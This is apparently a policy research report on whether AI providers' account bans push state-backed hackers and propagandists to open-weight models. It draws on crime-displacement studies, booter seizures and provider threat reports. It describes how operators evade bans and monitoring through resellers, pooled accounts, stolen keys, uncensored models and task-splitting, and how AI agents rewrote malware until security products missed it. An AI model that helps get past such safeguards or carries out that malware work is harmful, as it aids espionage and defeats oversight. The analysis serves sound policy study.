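# Do account bans on closed AI models push state-backed operators to open-weight models?

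## What an account ban does and how displacement can be measured

When OpenAI, Anthropic or another AI developer links an account to a hacking group or a covert propaganda campaign, it closes the account and sometimes publishes what it found. The ban only takes away access to that company's service, so the people behind the account keep their computers, colleagues, budget and orders.

Some of those people are state-backed operators, meaning people or groups who work for a government's intelligence, military or police bodies, either directly or under contract. A common objection is that banning them achieves little because they can move to open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers that training produces, and then run or modify them. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. If the objection is right, bans cause displacement, meaning the activity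 moves to another tool instead of stopping.

How far that is true depends first on where a model runs. Public weights do not always mean invisible use.

### Who can see the use, and who can stop it

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's service or its partners, so every request passes through a company's servers. OpenAI by default keeps API prompts, responses and the output of its automated classifiers for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for its strongest models, both on its own service and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse is visible only across many requests.

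The companies do not see everything their users do. Both let some business customers opt out of data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing checks for those customers judged each interaction on its own, although attackers may spread their work over several accounts or pass it off as routine research. OpenAI is testing automated checks that look across interactions without letting staff read them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research review by an international group of experts, similarly finds that monitoring helps developers end service for malicious users, but that some misuse is hard to detect, for example when a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. Figures on banned operators therefore cover only those a company caught.

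When a model's weights are open, control passes from the developer to whoever runs the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe two cases from OpenAI. The company withdrew an April 2025 update of its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can release safety filters with the weights, but whoever runs the model can turn them off.

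*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places where an open-weight model can run: the user's own machines, a general cloud service, and a platform that specialises in hosting models. By default, the model's developer can't see how it is used in any of them, though the cloud or hosting company may be able to.

A company that hosts an open-weight model on its servers can log use, refuse requests and ban users much as OpenAI can. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, also sells access to the models directly. In its terms of service, DeepSeek (2025) reserves the right to suspend or close accounts, forbid re-registration, keep records of suspected crimes and report them to the authorities. Chinese law governs those terms, so the threat of these measures should worry an operator working for the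 Chinese state less than it worries other users.

Other companies host the same weights, and a developer's ban does not apply to their customers. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, promises never to send prompts back to a model's creator. Hosts also tend to know less about their customers' work than closed providers do. According to DeepInfra's *Data privacy*, the company generally logs no request content but reserves the right to log a small portion for debugging or security. According to Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance*, its service for passing requests to hosts stores neither the requests nor the answers. OpenRouter, which routes requests among many providers, classifies those providers by whether they retain nothing, retain prompts only to prevent abuse, or retain them more broadly, and customers can restrict their requests to providers with a given policy. An operator can choose the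 host that retains the least. That host could still close an account because of a tip or a suspicious payment, but it would rarely have the kind of records that a closed provider relies on.

An operator can also rent bare servers and load the weights onto them. The cloud company then knows who pays and can end the rental, but it does not ordinarily read the prompts. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists three measures the company could take in theory: checking customers' identities, scanning a targeted subset of their activity, or watching for unusual patterns of computing. Critics say the identity checks conflict with privacy rules. Watching for unusual patterns might miss a search for software flaws, which could use a lot of computing and still look ordinary to a large cloud company.

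Operators avoid relying on any outside company only if they self-host, which means running the model on hardware they control. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune, and they expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. That group includes national intelligence services but may not include small contractors. A model's trained-in refusals are easier to overcome than these resource demands, since others have already removed them. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, between January 2024 and March 2026. This count measures how many such models are available and doesn't show who downloads them.

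| Arrangement | Who can see the prompts | Who can cut the operator off |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | The developer | The developer |
| Open-weight model on its developer's service | The developer | The developer, on that service only |
| Open-weight model on another company's service | The host, which may keep no copy | The host, on that service only |
| Open-weight model on rented servers | The cloud company, if it inspects its customers' machines | The cloud company, by ending the rental |
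| Self-hosted open-weight model | The operator | No outside company |

### The bans of February 2024

Companies began announcing such bans on 14 February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft jointly reported that they had cut off five state-affiliated groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) briefly describes each group, and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) also identifies whom each one works for.

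Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft links to Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging. Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked for experts on defence in the Asia-Pacific region and drafted text that could be used for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get into a victim's accounts. Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, asked for help with code, phishing and hiding malware from detection. Charcoal Typhoon, one of two Chinese groups, researched companies and debugged scripts. The other, Salmon Typhoon, translated technical papers and asked about intelligence agencies. It also asked for code that looked malicious, but the model refused.

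The investigation began with the groups' infrastructure, meaning the servers and addresses they work from, rather than with chat logs. Microsoft already tracked that infrastructure and shared what it saw with OpenAI, which then looked for misuse on its own platform. A group that returned through infrastructure Microsoft had not yet mapped could not be recognized this way. Microsoft also committed to telling other AI providers when it finds a known group using their services, a measure aimed at operators who move between companies. OpenAI conceded that it would "not be able to stop every instance".

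Neither company thought the groups had gained much. OpenAI's tests had found that GPT-4, its best model then, added only limited, incremental help for malicious hacking beyond what tools without AI already offered. If so, operators lost little when they were banned and regained little by switching to another model. That finding is almost three years old and does not apply to the models of late 2026. Anthropic now puts its strongest models under special rules because their abilities, including in cybersecurity, are a substantial step up and create elevated risk if misused. A ban can therefore take more capability away from an operator than it could in 2024, and the operator can regain more by switching models.

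OpenAI extended the practice to covert influence operations on 30 May 2024 with *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (OpenAI, 2024). *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks by October 2025. That total includes scams and other abuse with no state behind it, so it does not measure how many state-backed operators have lost an account.

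### What a banned operator can do next

A state-backed operator who loses an account has six options:

1. Open new accounts.
2. Buy or steal access, for instance from an access reseller, a middleman who sells use of closed models through pooled, shared or stolen accounts.
3. Use another company's closed model.
4. Use a hosted open-weight model.
5. Self-host an open-weight model.
6. Work without AI.

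Only hosting and self-hosting involve open weights. With hosting, a company can still cut off the operator's access, so the familiar picture of an operator whom nobody can cut off applies only to self-hosting.

Regaining access to a closed model after a ban can be quick and cheap. Just Security reports that commercial proxy services ran large networks of fraudulent accounts for three Chinese AI labs and replaced banned accounts within hours. The labs wanted Claude's answers for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Because the labs are companies and not state hackers, the case shows that such access is available but not that intelligence services buy it. Lawfare reports that Chinese users of such resellers pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official prices for Claude. Some resellers charge for a frontier model but secretly send the request to a cheaper or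 open-weight one, so an operator might end up using an open-weight model without choosing it or even knowing it.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China or Hong Kong (Fortune, 2026). Operators in China who used ChatGPT had already found a way around that restriction before they were banned, and a ban mostly means they have to find one again.

Operators also combine the options. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes actors, apparently from China, who used or tried to use both OpenAI's models and those of another American lab, in one case for what looked like a surveillance operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) states more generally that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. An operator could draft posts with a closed model and do the sensitive planning with an open-weight model on their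 own machine. It therefore makes more sense to measure what share of the work moves than to count operators as having switched or stayed.

### Three claims inside one

The claim that bans push state-backed operators to open-weight models has three parts, each needing a different kind of evidence: that operators use open-weight models, that they do so because of bans, and that they lose little by switching.

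The easiest claim to establish is that state-backed groups use open-weight models at all. Finding such a model on one server or in one piece of malware reliably tied to a state-backed group would prove this, but would not show how often it happens.

Cause is much harder to establish, because operators have other reasons to choose open weights. Closed models may be unavailable where they live. Chinese open models are significantly cheaper than American ones, according to Fortune. Kapoor and colleagues point out that users who run a model locally don't have to give sensitive data to a third party. They had hospitals and banks in mind, but a foreign intelligence service has an especially strong reason to keep its data from an American company. If a group was self-hosting before it lost any account, the loss cannot explain the choice. However, some operators may avoid closed models from the start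 because they expect the provider to read their prompts and expose them. Enforcement would have displaced those operators too, but ban records would not show it because they had no accounts to ban.

An operator who switches to an open-weight model needs hardware and staff time, and faces delay and a capability gap. The capability gap is the difference between the best closed and best open-weight models, measured in test scores or in months. In 2026, according to Fortune, DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier. How much such a lag matters depends on the task. It may not affect an operator who needs fluent Spanish for fake news articles, but even a few weeks' lag may hinder one who is looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software.

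### Putting numbers on a ban

A simple definition keeps the three statements apart:

Effect of a ban = expected output without the ban − expected output with the ban

Output means what the operator is tasked with producing over a fixed period, such as intrusions, stolen documents or posts that reach an audience. "Expected" means averaged over the possible responses, weighted by their likelihood. Uplift, measured on the same scale, is how much more an operator achieves with a model than without one.

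Kapoor and colleagues apply similar reasoning to publishing weights. They use the term marginal risk for the extra misuse risk that open models create beyond that of closed models and older technology such as web search. For bans, this means comparing the world after a ban with what would have happened without it, rather than with a world in which nobody misuses AI.

Take an invented example; none of its numbers comes from data. An operator's output is 100 with a closed model and 30 without AI, so the uplift is 70. After a ban, half of the operators regain access to a closed model and reach 80, since they lose time and money on the way. Three in ten switch to open weights and reach 60. Two in ten stop using AI and fall back to 30. Expected output is then

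0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 64

The ban removes 36 of the 70 points of uplift. Of the 34 points that remain, 25 come from regained access (0.5 × 50) and 9 from open weights (0.3 × 30). In this example, open-weight models weaken the ban, but new and borrowed accounts weaken it almost three times as much. A provider that wanted to make the ban more effective would do better to work on those accounts.

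The answer depends on the inputs. In the next table, whose numbers are also invented, operators who regain access always reach 80 and those who stop using AI always fall to 30.

| Regain access | Switch to open weights | Stop using AI | Output on open weights | Uplift removed by the ban | Uplift kept through regained access | Uplift kept through open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 60 | 36 | 25 | 9 |
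| 50% | 30% | 20% | 95 | 25.5 | 25 | 19.5 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 60 | 41 | 5 | 24 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 95 | 13 | 5 | 52 |

The critics' full claim holds only if many operators switch and the open-weight model is almost as useful as the closed one. With both conditions met, the ban removes 13 points out of 70, and open weights account for nearly all of what is left. If output on open weights is 95, nearly as good as on the closed model, but half of the operators regain access, regained access still preserves more uplift than switching does. If eight in ten operators switch but the open-weight model gets them only to 60, the ban removes 41 points. That is more than in the original example, because the ban has moved people from a good tool to a mediocre one.

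Even the last row does not show that the ban moved anyone to open weights. Suppose the eight in ten had been using open weights all along, for secrecy or price. Output without the ban would then have been 96 rather than 100 (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 95), and output with it would still be 87. The ban would have reduced output by 9 points, all from the two in ten who had used the closed model, and no one would have been displaced to open weights. What operators ran after the ban would be the same in both situations. Telling them apart requires a record of what operators ran before the ban, or a comparison with similar operators who kept their accounts.

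The formula also omits what a provider learns about an operator's aims by watching him. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it uses lessons from state-affiliated actors' abuse to improve its safeguards, and that it regularly exchanges information about these actors with industry partners. If a ban sends the operator to his own server, the provider can no longer learn from watching him, even if his output falls.

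Nobody directly observes what share of banned operators return to closed models, move to open-weight models or go back to working by hand. A provider can recognise an operator who returns to its own service and may hear from a competitor about one who moved there, but it cannot see the use of a self-hosted model. Providers' reports will therefore tend to overstate returns to closed models relative to moves to open weights. An operator who disappears from a provider's logs may be running a model on their own hardware, working by hand again, or using an account the provider has not yet found.

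## What happened in comparable crackdowns

Outsiders cannot see whether a banned operator starts running a model on his own server, but other restrictions have left records from before and after. Criminologists have counted burglaries in the streets around a protected area, and computer scientists have counted online attacks before and after police closed the websites that sold them. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw a leading AI model from every customer at once. None of these cases involves a state-backed operator who lost an account, but they give some idea of how often people replace something that has become harder to get, and what they lose by switching.

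### Displacement in ordinary crime

Situational crime prevention, such as better locks or cameras, makes a particular crime harder or riskier in a particular setting without trying to change the offender's motives. An account ban does much the same to a hacking group. Both face the objection that offenders will simply go elsewhere.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) tested that objection on 102 evaluations of such measures, which contained 574 separate checks for side effects. It found displacement in 26 percent of the checks. In 27 percent, crime also fell in places, or against targets, that the measure did not cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

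To detect either effect, an evaluator typically compares three areas: the target area A, a surrounding area B to which crime might move, and a control area C, far enough away that the measure should not affect it. One common formula is the weighted displacement quotient, where 0 marks the crime count before the measure and 1 the count after it:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by C, the control area's count, removes changes that affect the whole city. Suppose burglaries in the target area fall from 100 to 60, those next door rise from 50 to 60, and the control area stays at 200. The quotient is (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ (0.30 − 0.50) = −0.25, so the rise next door offset a quarter of the reduction in the target area. If crime in the target area fell, a negative quotient means displacement, and a value below −1 means that displacement exceeded the reduction. If burglaries next door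 had fallen to 40 instead, the quotient would be +0.25, which indicates a diffusion of benefits.

The review's percentages are much rougher than this. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The appendix recommends the resulting numbers only as a general guide. The 26 percent is a share of checks, not of prevented crime. Thirteen of the evaluations allowed a comparison of volumes, and where crime did move, less moved on average than was prevented. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, came to a similar view of policing aimed at small areas. They found that in most cases crime fell in the surrounding areas too, although they could not test that pattern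 statistically.

Such results count against the idea that displacement is inevitable. They apply less well to AI, because researchers most often look for crime that moves from one place to another. A hacker who replaces Claude with a downloaded model changes his tools rather than his location, which criminologists call tactical displacement. Police records that show burglaries moving to the next street may not show a change of method, so the studies may have missed some displacement.

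### Police seizures of attack services

Online markets offer a closer comparison. A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers need almost no skill, and a month of attacks typically costs $10 to $20. As with a closed model, someone else runs the service, so customers can lose access suddenly.

In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured how police action affected the booter market between June 2016 and April 2019. Their main data came from decoy machines that attackers used to bounce traffic at victims, not knowing they were decoys. They used a statistical model to predict the number of attacks each week from the long-term trend and the season, and measured the effect of a police action as the shortfall from that prediction. They also collected the running totals of attacks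 that booters publish to impress customers.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues) applies the same kind of model to a larger operation. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then working. In May 2023 police seized the domains of another 11, most of them sites that had reopened after the first round. Police redirected the seized domains to the researchers' own page, which logged who kept trying to visit.

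The last column of the table shows each fall in attacks averaged over 52 weeks, assuming that attacks immediately returned to their trend afterwards.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Fall over a full year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hacking forum bans booter adverts, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 7.5% | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of Webstresser, then the biggest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 1.2% | Collier and colleagues |
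| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 6.2% | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of 48 booters, December 2022 | 20–40% | about 6 weeks | 2–5% | Vu and colleagues |
| Seizure of 11 booters, May 2023 | no clear effect | none | none | Vu and colleagues |

These estimates may be too high. Collier and colleagues first looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions, then matched them to events in the news, and they acknowledge that some of the drops may have unknown causes. The December 2022 figure includes a holiday effect of uncertain size, because some of the datasets also recorded a significant fall around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable operation.

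HackForums, a large English-language forum, expelled its booter community by deleting the section where booters advertised, after a phone call between the forum's owner and an FBI agent. A replacement forum opened a few months later and had almost 800 members and more than 7,000 posts when it closed in April 2018. Later forums of the same name never became popular. Booters turned to Discord and Telegram channels that each promoted a single service, so customers no longer had one place to compare them. The forum ban shut no booter, but the fall in attacks that followed it lasted longer than any other in the table. The arrest of two major booter operators seven weeks before the ban may have contributed.

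When police closed booters directly, customers mostly moved to other booters. The December 2018 operation removed two of the three largest, and the third ended up with about 60 percent of the recovering market. Some smaller sites stopped working properly because they had too many new customers. In March 2019, one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. From that month, the attack totals reported by booters kept growing, while decoy machines recorded a flatter trend. Collier and colleagues attribute the difference to a switch from bounced traffic to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that attack directly. Sellers made this switch after customers had already looked for the same service elsewhere.

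Sellers got back online faster than they regained visitors. Of the 48 booters (sites that sell denial-of-service attacks) seized in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, but visits to the new sites were 80 to 90 percent lower than to the old ones. Attacks fell by much less than visits, probably in part because the two largest booters, which accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks, were not seized in December 2022 or in the second operation in May 2023. All 11 booters seized in May came back, after a median of 42 hours. Nine had been seized before, and the median time from registering a new domain to running a working site was by then about an hour. The sellers' practice at recovering cannot fully explain the May operation's lack of effect, because that operation was also smaller.

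Few people may switch to a substitute even when it is freely available. PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. Only 11 percent of the customers who had paid one large booter, vDOS, through PayPal then switched to Bitcoin, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS probably still stayed profitable until the police arrested its operators.

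### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the order at 5:21 pm Washington time. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

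The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. According to his log (Willison, 2026), the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm Washington time, and the error message told users to switch to Opus 4.8, another of Anthropic's closed models.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations, more than 100 according to 9to5Mac, use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Customers had access to Fable for only three days before losing it for just under 19, so few can have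 built much around it.

If the suspension pushed many customers to open-weight models, those models' share of use should have jumped after 12 June. Some of that jump should have disappeared in July, unless the experience had put customers off for good. The most detailed public usage data come from OpenRouter, which counts tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models processed 61.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 7 to 13 September, compared with 21.8 trillion for American models. Chinese models had then led for twenty weeks in a row, so the streak began in the week of 27 April, more than six weeks before the suspension and before Fable had gone on sale. The suspension therefore cannot have caused the lead. The streak was still going in the week ending 22 November,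 almost five months after Fable's return, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The suspension may have widened the lead for a few weeks, but we can't tell that just from knowing which country's models led each week.

A second platform, the cloud company Vercel's AI gateway, counts open-weight and closed models separately. In August 2026, open-weight models handled a majority of its tokens for the first time, at 56 percent (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Customers alarmed by the events of June could have switched over the summer, but price could explain the timing just as well, since the average price per token on the platform fell by 23.2 percent.

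Other events in the same weeks make the two stories harder to separate. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That gave customers another reason to doubt their access to American models. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reports that a Chinese model had just matched a top American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks. Customers might therefore have switched because the alternatives had improved.

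Token counts are also a poor measure of how many people changed models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts traffic at 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Over the same period, the share sent by automated agents rose from 19 to 79 percent. An agent may reread its own work dozens or hundreds of times during a task, so a few companies running agents on a cheap model can use more tokens than thousands of people who never switched.

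Both platforms count only requests that pass through them, so they miss customers who deal with Anthropic directly and anyone running a model on their own hardware. OpenRouter's national totals are also an imperfect measure of open-weight use, because some Chinese models are closed. A proper test would follow customers who used Fable between 9 and 12 June and compare what they ran over the next three weeks with what similar customers of other closed models ran. Without that comparison, the public figures show that open-weight use was high and growing in 2026, but not that the suspension added to it.

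### How far state-backed operators resemble these cases

Most booter customers were amateurs. Only about 2 percent of the visits that Vu and colleagues logged came through a public proxy, and none through the anonymity network Tor. Many customers wrongly believed that buying attacks was legal. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search adverts warning young people that it was a crime. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British addresses stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American addresses kept rising. A military intelligence officer would learn nothing from such an advert. To the extent that attacks fell because customers were frightened or could not find another site, the fall is a poor guide to what a state would do.

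The people who ran the booters are a better comparison for state-backed operators. They had income at stake, some kept spare domains ready, and about half were back within days. Proxy services were similarly quick to replace banned Claude accounts, doing so within hours according to Just Security. But a reopened booter had to win back its customers, and most of them stayed away. A state-backed operator has no customers to win back, so it can make full use of a model as soon as it has one that works.

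Seizures and account bans also affect the market differently. After a seizure, everyone who used the closed site needs a new one at the same time, and that surge overwhelmed the smaller booters. A ban shuts out one operator and leaves other suppliers' capacity unchanged, so a replacement should be easier to find. But while one booter is much like another, an open-weight model may be less capable than the closed model it replaces.

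States can also wait out a disruption. In the booter studies, even the more successful actions reduced attacks by less than 8 percent over a full year, and an intelligence service running a campaign over several years could tolerate a setback of that size. Losing ten weeks would matter more to a group ordered to influence an election on a fixed date. Because states have more money, staff and patience than petty offenders, they should replace a lost tool more often, so the 26 percent displacement figure from crime prevention is more likely to be too low for them than too high. However, that figure covers every kind of displacement and does not measure how much would be to open-weight models. The booter market suggests that people try the nearest equivalent first, which for a banned operator would be another account with the same company or a competitor.

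Unlike banned operators, Fable's customers had no need for secrecy and could move to a hosted open-weight model on price alone, which would make the suspension look more likely than a ban to push users to open-weight models. But they also had more reason to stay with Anthropic, because they lost only two of its models, could keep using Opus 4.8 under the same account, and had been told that Anthropic was working to restore access. A ban removes all of a company's models at once, with no promise of return.

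## Provider reports on state operators who return after a ban

AI companies are the only outsiders who regularly see state-backed operators lose accounts, and they sometimes see the same operators return. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published such cases, most of them on closed models. Few of the published cases follow one operator from a ban to a return, and several involve contractors or marketing firms whose ties to a government are uncertain.

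### Preparing to lose an account

Some operators set up replacement accounts before they need them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an attempt by UNC6201, a group with links to China, to use a publicly available script that automatically opens premium accounts with AI services and then cancels them. Google sees such tools as a way to use the best models at scale while protecting the work from bans.

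UNC5673, which has mainly targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used relay software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts and forwards requests through them. If Anthropic closed the Claude accounts, the group could keep using Gemini and OpenAI's models. Spreading requests over many accounts also makes it harder for any one company to see a pattern.

Google does not report having banned either group before, so these are not documented returns. The groups may also have had other motives, since anyone working from mainland China needs an indirect route to these models even without a ban. Google adds that attackers use pools to share costs and exploit free trials. Still, a group with accounts at three companies would lose little if one of them banned it.

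PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones, was also designed to keep working if Google cancels a key it uses to access Gemini. The malware sends Gemini a description of the screen, then taps or swipes according to the model's answer. Its operators can remotely replace the key on an infected phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group does not link PROMPTSPY to any state.

### Operators who came back or changed supplier

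OpenAI's most detailed account of an operator returning after a ban is about Stop News, a covert influence operation from Russia that ran fake news outlets aimed at Africa and Britain. OpenAI first reported banning its accounts in October 2024. A year later, Nimmo and colleagues described a second set of banned accounts that had been writing for the same outlets. They think a marketing company probably ran the operation, because the accounts also produced adverts for what looked like Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling. It is not known who paid for the propaganda, so Stop News may be a state contractor, but this is unproven.

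In 2024 the operation had generated an unusual number of images, but when it returned it mostly asked ChatGPT for text. It had also started working on videos. The operators had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, then they cut it into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each one, apparently to feed into another company's model. OpenAI could not tell which model that was or whether its weights were open. The operators may have turned to a second supplier because of the ban or because short videos are popular.

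Stop News did not gain much of an audience after it regained access. Its main Africa-focused account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four reposts. Its YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared the videos or that news outlets had cited them.

OpenAI also found that an influence operation it banned in 2024, which it calls A2Z, was run by the same actor as a network Anthropic had found on Claude. OpenAI recognised the actor from details of the network that Anthropic published in 2025. It has not established whether the actor moved to Claude because of the ban or had been using both services all along. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the network as a commercial service that sold influence to clients, so this is another case without a clear state employer.

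The only return that can be roughly dated involves biology rather than hacking or propaganda. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, and at least one was working on a state-sponsored grant. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, while the scientists kept using Claude through partner companies that do not retain data.

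Part of the platform's work moved to other models. Its developer had already built a way to send a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse, and after the ban he extended it to other, more permissive models. Anthropic does not say whether any of them had open weights. Claude's refusals seem to have contributed more to the move than the ban did, because the developer started rerouting questions before he lost any account. Even then he kept using Claude for the rest of the work.

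The best evidence of interest in an open-weight model comes from a group of Chinese-language ChatGPT accounts. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks. OpenAI considers this targeting typical of work for Chinese intelligence. The operators used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and debug malware. They also researched how DeepSeek could automate the phishing by reading web pages, listing targets and writing something likely to interest each one.

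Nimmo and colleagues could not confirm whether the operators built this system or which model it would have used. The operators were looking into DeepSeek while they still had ChatGPT, so losing these accounts cannot explain their interest. OpenAI's summary refers to an external API, which suggests a hosted model rather than one running on the operators' own hardware.

Sometimes it is unclear what operators used after a ban. OpenAI banned accounts used to write posts about the Philippines, Vietnam and Hong Kong for a network from China. The Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found part of the network still posting on X after the ban. The later posts could have come from a new ChatGPT account, another company's model, a self-hosted model or people writing without AI.

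OpenAI kept finding influence operations on its models throughout 2026. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, covers two clusters of accounts that probably came from China. Its August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, describes accounts that hid their Russian operators while promoting a supposed institute of experts in Israel. Its October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. Influence operators were still using closed models after more than two years of public bans, even though more free open-weight models had become available.

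### Two hacking operations on Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 findings include two espionage operations that relied heavily on Claude. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 ran the first. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reporting that ties the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

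The group used Claude at every stage, from finding targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products had detected the group's malware. If any had, the agents rewrote and retested it until none did. People chose the targets and adjusted the agents' written instructions.

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. They targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions, and took citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from an agency in Southeast Asia. Claude coordinated teams of agents that looked for weaknesses in networks, wrote malware and searched security products for unknown flaws. One workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

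It is unclear how directly GTG-10007 served the Chinese state. Anthropic calls the group's work espionage and found that it collected military and policy documents in line with state intelligence priorities, but names no agency that employed or paid the operators. The operators also did their most hands-on hacking against victims inside China, which one would not expect from a foreign intelligence unit.

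Anthropic does not say whether GTG-10007 or GTG-20006 tried to return. It banned the accounts it tied to GTG-10007 and added monitoring to catch related activity. For GTG-20006, it reports only that it disrupted the operation. It gives no start or end date for either operation, but all the hacking cases it describes fall between December 2025 and August 2026.

The bans ended the groups' use of Claude through the accounts Anthropic had found, but the groups kept what they already had, including stolen mailboxes and GTG-10007's private collection of working exploits. They can also reuse instructions written for Claude with another model that is good enough at coding. The bans did more harm to work that needed a model continuously. Without a capable model, someone at GTG-20006 has to notice each time a security product detects the group's malware and then rewrite it by hand. A ban therefore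 does the most damage to operators who need a model every day, and they also have the strongest reason to find a replacement quickly.

Anthropic found malicious hacking only on its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not on Claude Fable or the Mythos models. Anthropic says Fable and Mythos have safeguards that make them much less useful for harmful hacking. Hackers also had less chance to use them, since Fable was on sale for only about two of the nine months and Mythos was never on sale. An open-weight model would therefore have to match Opus, not Fable, to replace what these groups used.

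### Stolen keys and access resellers

Criminals make account bans much less effective by stealing API keys, the codes that let a program use a closed model and bill a customer's account. A company can cancel a stolen key, but the thief can switch to another, and until the key is cancelled, the activity appears to come from its rightful owner. Anthropic does not report that any of the operators in the next two paragraphs worked for a state.

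Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from several victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties and news outlets, relying entirely on stolen keys for AI access. Anthropic could not identify state backing in either case.

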